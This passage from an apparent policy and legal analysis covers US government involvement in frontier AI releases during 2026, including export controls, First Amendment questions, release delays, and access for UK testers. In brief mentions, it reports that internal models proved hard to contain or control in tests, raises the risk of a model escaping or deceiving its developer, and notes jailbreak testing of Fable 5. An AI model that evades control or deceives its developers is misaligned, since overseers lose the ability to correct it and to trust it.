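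Courts have often accepted this kind of argument about software. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed the ban burdened speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data.

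The argument that the government is regulating conduct, not speech, is weaker when the danger lies in a model's answers. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a group wanted to teach designated terrorist organisations how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government argued that the law banned conduct, namely giving material support to terrorists. The Supreme Court found that the conduct in this case consisted of communicating a message, and applied a more demanding test. It still ruled for the government, without requiring it to show that an attack was imminent.

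| What the rule restricts | Test a court would probably apply | Developer's best point | Government's best point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing research or training code | Close to the Pentagon Papers test if officials ban particular findings | People read it to learn | *Progressive*, if the danger is comparable |
| Publishing weights | Intermediate scrutiny | Scientists study weights, and users speak with them | Nobody can recall them |
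| Particular outputs | Strict scrutiny | The rule picks out subjects | *Holder* |
| All API access | Intermediate scrutiny, unless the order is really about particular answers | It stops harmless conversations too | The TikTok ruling |

An order can move from one row to another, as happened with Fable 5. Commerce first shut off the whole model, then reviewed its filters. speechmap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* calls the result the first speech boundary that a government negotiated in a frontier model, and quotes Lutnick as saying his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. Discussing filter settings is much closer to regulating content than asking whether a model can break into a network. But Anthropic agreed to the changes, so a user who objected would have to show that the government had forced the company to make them.

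A developer could also argue that an order is poorly matched to its purpose. EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, argued in June 2026 that other models with similar hacking abilities were not subject to export controls. EFF accepted that real cyber risks might justify limited rules, but considered export controls especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards.

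Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing law for models would probably survive, and that a ban on publishing AI research would be far harder to defend. That seems right for a law that covers only a few very capable models, sets a published test and requires a quick decision. The June letter would have been harder to defend. It set no criteria for approval, left it to Anthropic to get the restriction lifted, and relied on a statute that limits court review. These resemble the faults the judges found in *Bernstein*.

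### When the state can require a report

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, which matters for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Courts are most lenient towards required factual disclosures in advertising and sales. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisement, a state can require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and must not be unduly burdensome. A stricter test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), requires a substantial government interest and a rule that directly serves that interest and goes no further than necessary.

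Lawfare explains that courts used to apply the *Zauderer* test to most factual disclosures by businesses. The Supreme Court unsettled this in 2018, when it ruled against a California law on notices in pregnancy centres. How likely a disclosure duty is to be upheld can now vary widely, depending on whether a judge considers it commercial speech and which test the judge then applies.

Two courts reached opposite results on California's platform transparency law, AB 587, because they applied different standards. The law required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and to report to the state on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. X Corp. sued, and in 2023 a district judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision in 2024.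 It held that the reports required companies to take positions on politically contested questions, so they were not commercial speech and had to pass strict scrutiny, which they would probably fail. In a 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce the reporting provisions, but the duty to publish terms of service remained.

The same court also blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court applied the First Amendment even though the assessments would have gone to the state in confidence. So developers could challenge the duty to file risk summaries under SB 53, although those summaries are confidential too. Coleman (2026), in slides for Kentucky legislators, cited this case as a warning that courts often strike down disclosure duties that are subjective, editorial or too burdensome.

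Most of SB 53 looks safer than AB 587. A model's release date and intended uses are facts, and an incident report resembles the reports that makers of other dangerous products file. New York's disclosure statement mostly requires names and addresses. The summaries of catastrophic risk are more open to challenge because they contain judgements about what might happen. California can argue that developers choose their own methods, and that whether a model can help make a nerve agent is a technical question, unlike what counts as hate speech. That is a good argument, but a company could still argue that a forecast of catastrophe is neither factual nor uncontroversial.

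A case about another California law, AB 2013, may settle some of this. The law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law, though he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to LawAI. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A ruling that AB 2013 must meet a stricter standard than *Zauderer* would invite challenges to SB 53, since a summary of training data is at least as factual as a risk assessment.

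### Clear authority from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress. A vague or little-used clause isn't enough. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an obscure section of the Clean Air Act to push the whole power industry away from coal.

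A general licence requirement for AI models would be easy to challenge in court if it were built on existing law, so Mark and Scher think a licensing regime would need new legislation. An order against one company is harder to challenge, because the government can describe it as an ordinary use of a 2018 statute that mentions emerging technologies and national security.

The doctrine's reach in foreign affairs is also unclear. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law, doesn't let the President impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the three dissenters thought it should not apply to foreign affairs. A developer can therefore cite the decision, but can't count on a court to accept an argument based on the doctrine.

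### Narrow review of export control decisions

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It generally requires an agency to give notice and take comments before making a rule, and it lets a court set aside arbitrary or inadequately explained decisions. Section 4821(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export control functions from these provisions, with narrow exceptions. A developer therefore can't use the APA to make Commerce explain why it restricted one model and not a similar one.

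The remaining option is to claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. A challenger has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the law isn't enough. The D.C. Circuit applied this test in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), in an opinion by Judge Katsas. Commerce had put a Chinese spinning mill on its list of restricted companies over forced labour. The company argued that the statute allowed listings for threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not for human rights abuses. The court ruled against the mill and called such claims "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate last attempt. It also gives the government extra deference on national security.

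Three other parts of the ruling would weaken an AI developer's case. The court doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an *ultra vires* claim at all. Much of the case against the June order rests on Commerce's regulations and its past opinions on whether remote access is an export, so a judge might accept all of those arguments and still uphold the order. The court also relied on a catch-all clause that lets the Secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out the statute, unless another law prohibits it. Finally, the mill pointed to a bill that would have added the missing power, and the court replied that an unenacted bill creates no clear command. Opponents of the June order make the same kind of argument from the Remote Access Security Act.

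Constitutional claims are harder to keep out of court, because the Supreme Court won't read a statute as barring judicial review of them unless Congress says so very clearly. The First Amendment may therefore be a developer's best basis for a challenge, despite doubts about whether a model is speech. Retaliation for criticising the government is a separate constitutional claim, and Anthropic won on it against the Pentagon in August (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

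A developer could also demand due process. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, the unclassified evidence against it before ordering it to sell several wind farm projects on security grounds. Anthropic, which said it had received only verbal evidence, might have asked for the same. But Ralls already owned the projects, whereas a developer would first have to persuade a court that it has a comparable right to offer its model to foreigners.

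### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic never brought any of these arguments against the June order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. It filed case No. 1:26-cv-02225 in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June 2026, 11 days after the order. The company called the damage to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic stayed out of the case and, when reporters asked about it, pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its partnership.

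Legion was a better plaintiff than most customers because some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, and the order covered them directly. The government could have told a purely American firm that the order didn't apply to it, and that Anthropic had chosen to switch the models off for everyone.

Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion asked the court to cancel the order and to suspend it in the meantime.

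The exemption would have been an immediate obstacle to the APA claim. The IEEPA claim was more inventive. IEEPA forbids the President to use it to restrict "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review says Fable 5 and its outputs arguably qualify. Federal judges relied on the same limit in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. But Commerce had cited the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such limit, so Legion would have needed to show why IEEPA's limit should apply to that Act too.

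Legion's remaining claim was that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act itself. Its best argument was probably that Commerce had ignored a specific command, if the department skipped section 4817's procedure for identifying emerging technologies. Commerce could have answered that its other legal ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, required no such procedure. Under the usual *ultra vires* standard, Legion would more likely have lost than won.

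Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Legion dropped the suit once it had access again, before a judge had ruled on these questions. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

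Legion might have been able to continue its suit. Courts normally dismiss a case when there is nothing left to stop, but withdrawing the challenged action doesn't always end it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit after the FBI had taken him off the No Fly List, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back. Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back, which would have helped Legion make the same argument. But Legion could already use the model, and continuing the suit would have meant more legal fees.

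## How government involvement has changed what is released

In 2026 the government interrupted one major release, Fable 5, for 18 days and held back another, GPT-5.6, for 13. It also kept British testers away from new American models for several weeks. Most other changes in how developers release models, such as stricter filters and separate versions for vetted customers, began as the developers' own decisions, though officials have since gained a say in some of them.

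### Major releases from April to December 2026

The government doesn't publish a list of models that have gone through the 30-day early-access framework, so outsiders depend on what developers and journalists report. A dash in the table means a point is unconfirmed, so officials may still have had access to the model.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Government access before release | Delay | Who got it first |
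|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | – | Anthropic chose to withhold it from the public | Selected organisations |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | US officials and the UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards | Offline from 12 June; Mythos 5 partly back on 26 June, Fable 5 on 1 July | Fable 5: everyone. Mythos 5: Project Glasswing partners |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June (preview) | CAISI tested it, and continued during the preview | 13 days from preview to general release | About 20 partners, whose names OpenAI shared with the government |
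| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September | US access –; the UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 | – | Fable 5.1: everyone. Mythos 5.1: a set of US organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | The White House wanted US tests before British ones | – | – |
| Gemini 4 | Autumn | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | The UK institute tested Mythos 5.2 | – | Fable 5.2: everyone. Mythos 5.2: organisations that Anthropic verifies |
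| GPT-6.2 | By November | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | By early December | – | – | – |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1 December | – | – | Anyone can download the weights |

Google DeepMind and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI test their models, a day after reports that the administration was considering preclearance, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI may well have tested Gemini 4 and Grok 4.7, but the agreements alone don't show that it did.

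### Later general release

Anthropic itself chose the longest known delay, withholding Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking abilities, before the White House had an executive order to apply. The NSA was already using the model by the time officials were discussing an order, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*. Anthropic had said it hoped to offer abilities at that level to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and it did so about two months later with Fable 5.

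The government clearly caused the 18-day shutdown that followed. It was also the main cause of the 13-day wait for GPT-5.6, though OpenAI also had some reason to be careful. A source told CNN that both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

It is less clear whether government involvement affected the release of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* mentions rumours that OpenAI would release it earlier in the summer, and says OpenAI paused some work on models after the Hugging Face break-in. If that pause delayed Astra, the cause was an accident during OpenAI's own testing, not a government review.

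The two known government delays total 31 days, which probably underestimates the full delay. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* notes that developers plan launches months ahead. If a developer builds a month of government access into its plan, it will launch on schedule and outsiders will not see a delay.

### Paired products and partner lists

Anthropic now offers its top model in two versions, Fable for the public and the less filtered Mythos for vetted organisations. It launched the first pair three days before the export control order, so the order can't have caused the split. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next pair. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* reports that OpenAI also gives selected organisations early access, through a programme called Daybreak.

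Releasing two versions of the model makes commercial sense even without pressure from officials. With only one version, Anthropic would have to either keep a very capable model from most customers or block the security researchers who need its hacking skills.

Officials have had more influence over who gets the restricted version. Benzinga notes that OpenAI and Anthropic used to choose the recipients themselves. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the two developers' new models. The White House maintained that developers decided the scope of their releases.

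That was not true of Mythos 5 in late June, when Anthropic legally needed Commerce's permission to restore it even to selected partners with foreign staff. It is harder to judge whether it was true after 30 June, when Commerce dropped the licence requirement. Anthropic kept coordinating with the government on adding partners, but it had already planned at launch, before the order, to expand access "in consultation with the US government". After the order, it also knew that officials could cut off access if they disagreed.

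By November, organisations could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's own verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This process is fairer to a company without contacts in Washington than a list that officials and a developer agree on in private, provided Anthropic actually makes the final decision.

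### Stricter filters

Fable 5 launched with filters for cybersecurity requests, biology and chemistry requests, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by distillation. Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

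All of this came before the June order. The government's involvement led to the additional filter that Anthropic trained during the shutdown, which also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests.

Anthropic loosened the filters less than three months later. It said medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions in Fable 5.1, and some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Customers had pushed for the change. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. It is unclear whether the change affected the June filter, but customers seem to have influenced Fable's filters at least as much as officials did.

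Anthropic also started keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to catch attacks spread over many requests. It presented this as its own safety measure, but investigators with a warrant can now also obtain conversations that some business customers would previously have had deleted immediately.

### Foreign users and staff

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, TechTarget reported. Ten days later, the export control order cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. When Mythos 5 returned, US organisations got it first.

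US organizations continued to get priority after Commerce lifted the controls. More than two months later, in September, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic had just expanded into 15 countries, so it probably would not have limited access this way without pressure from officials.

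Fable was different, because foreigners could use it again from 1 July. But they still can't be sure of keeping access to American models. A hospital in Canada that builds a service on one now has to consider that it could lose access in a single evening.

The order also gave developers a reason to check their users' nationality. A developer with a reliable check could keep serving Americans under a similar order and lose much less revenue. But officials might use the power more readily if developers had such checks, since American customers would no longer complain.

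### The request to keep new models from British testers

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

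The request came from ONCD, the White House office that had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The administration official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official also said that the developers were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

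If this was already the policy, officials had not enforced it strictly enough to stop the UK institute from testing Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. The institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short testing period. American testers may have started first each time, in which case only the stricter enforcement was new.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to the institute, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to the launch of Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. British testers can still use the public version once a model is on sale, but they lose the time to test it before launch and, in many cases, access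 to a version with fewer safeguards, which they need to find out what the model can do.

The US government had some reason to test the model before the British institute did. A model that can break into American networks is dangerous whoever uses it, and an agency may want to repair those networks before more people work with the model. But the British institute is part of an allied government, and it can test a model through an API without getting the weights. The request also made the better-funded testers wait for the smaller American team. Suppose each team needs two weeks and the launch is three weeks away. Both can finish in time if they start together. If the British have to wait for the Americans, they get only one week, and the developer may launch before they have found the most serious problems.

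The White House soon reversed the ban. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again share models with the UK institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes this to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the decision covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Testing seems to have resumed, because the system card for Mythos 5.2, published in November, has a section on the institute's tests (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

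Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while Politico and Reuters describe a request. None of these accounts mentions a statute or a formal order, so "request" is the better word. At least one developer still complied. The reversal was just as informal, so Britain has no more protection against another request than it had in September.

### Open weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so the timing of a review matters more for an open-weight model than for one behind an API. Suppose testers find a dangerous ability 20 days after launch, and defenders need a year to protect themselves against it. An API developer can limit the exposure to 20 days, but attackers with open weights have the whole year. Officials therefore have to review an open-weight model before release if the review is to prevent anything.

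Filters are also less effective on open models. Anthropic's extra filter in June worked because every request passed through its servers. Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out any separate filter and train away many of the model's refusals. Testers of an open model therefore mainly need to know what it can do, since users may remove its safeguards.

The government's framework covers only closed models, according to Giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. It mainly affects OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Nvidia develop open models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

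The best defence of this exclusion is that American open models are not the most capable. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, a December 2026 article by The Rundown AI, reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. A Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests. Delaying Ergo's release by 30 days would probably have protected nobody, because attackers already had other strong models.

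This defence depends on American open models staying behind. If one of them passed the classified cyber threshold, the framework would exclude the kind of release where a mistake would do the most harm. Developers could solve much of the problem by offering the model to defenders through an API for a few weeks before publishing the weights. Among open models, the government could also review only those clearly more capable than any already available to download, which would exempt most open-source developers.

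### Models that stay inside the company

Most of the rules and arrangements, including the 30 days of access in Executive Order 14409, apply when a model leaves the company. A developer can use a model internally for months without being subject to them, although California requires large developers to send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. Export law is a partial exception, because the June order issued under it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

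A developer that expects a long review, or fears an order like the one in June, can keep its best model for its own researchers and still benefit greatly from it. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, a research nonprofit, that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly up to three times. At 1.9 times, 19 months of research would take ten. However, the developer gives up sales while it holds the model back, and companies with large computing bills can't do that indefinitely. Stricter release rules make waiting more attractive, especially if a weaker model is already selling well.

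Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

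The Axios report shows that developers are considering keeping models internal, but it attributes this to the danger of the models rather than a wish to avoid officials. The government may have added to developers' caution, since a company that releases an unsafe model now risks losing the model. The report doesn't show how much that fear affects their decisions.

Six days later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. The pause on releases could plausibly be linked to June, when Lutnick made his withdrawal of the controls depend on Anthropic dealing with security risks. But Anthropic had already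 held back Mythos Preview in April for much the same reason, so its own judgement is the simpler explanation.

The release pause reduces the danger that customers will misuse a new model, but it does nothing about a model that escapes or deceives its developer during internal use. It could even widen the gap between the models the company has and those outsiders can examine. Amodei addressed part of this problem separately with an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable, which no release rule would have required. The overall effect may still be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

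Keeping a model internal also does not protect it from theft. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK institute, told the *Guardian* that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, Butcher reported. A rule meant to limit danger from the most capable models should therefore apply when a developer starts using one widely inside the company, even if the developer never plans to sell it.

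### Benefits and costs

The benefit officials mention most is time to patch software. In one test, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in only 31 minutes, Axios reported. If attackers can do the same, a company that takes two weeks to install a patch is exposed for almost all of that time. Giving defenders a head start clearly makes sense, but the longest one so far came from Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview, and the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 reached only about 20 partners. To judge what the government's involvement added, outsiders would need to know how many flaws the partners found and fixed during the preview.

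The evidence for independent tests is better. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI then fixed, and British testers got closer to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 than the outside testers Anthropic had hired. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during its talks with officials. Developers had agreed to most of this testing before the events of June, so it doesn't depend on officials having the power to stop a release.

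Classified knowledge is the benefit that outsiders can least check. The NSA knows which networks matter most and what foreign hackers are trying to do, which a developer can't find out by itself. This knowledge could justify a warning about a model that looks harmless in public tests, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it ever has. The public arguments over Fable 5 concerned a jailbreak that Amazon had found without any classified information.

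However, the known delays were short. Tyler Saltsman, who runs the security company EdgeRunner AI, told TechTarget that a short review is often worth it for business customers if it makes a model more secure. George Ng of GGWP, a content moderation company, expected delays to have little effect on ordinary office work but more on advanced uses in cybersecurity and defence. If he is right, delays hurt some of the cybersecurity and defence users the reviews are supposed to help.

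No public evidence so far shows that officials chose partners for political reasons, though favouritism remains a risk. A more likely problem is that reviews favour large companies, which can absorb them more easily, even if officials have no bad intentions. Lisa Falzone of the security company Athena Security told TechTarget that passing a federal review could become a selling point. A start-up that officials never invited could then lose customers even if its model was just as safe.

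Secrecy makes all these questions harder to answer. For example, a customer can't tell whether a model is late because testers found a serious flaw or because an official was slow to reply.

Trust abroad has fallen, but the loss is hard to measure. Foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight, and a close ally had to lobby to regain access for its testers. Britain asked for access rather than turning away from American models, which suggests the damage is limited while those models remain the best available. Officials could avoid much of this damage, because testing a model before release doesn't require them to choose its customers or keep allied testers out.
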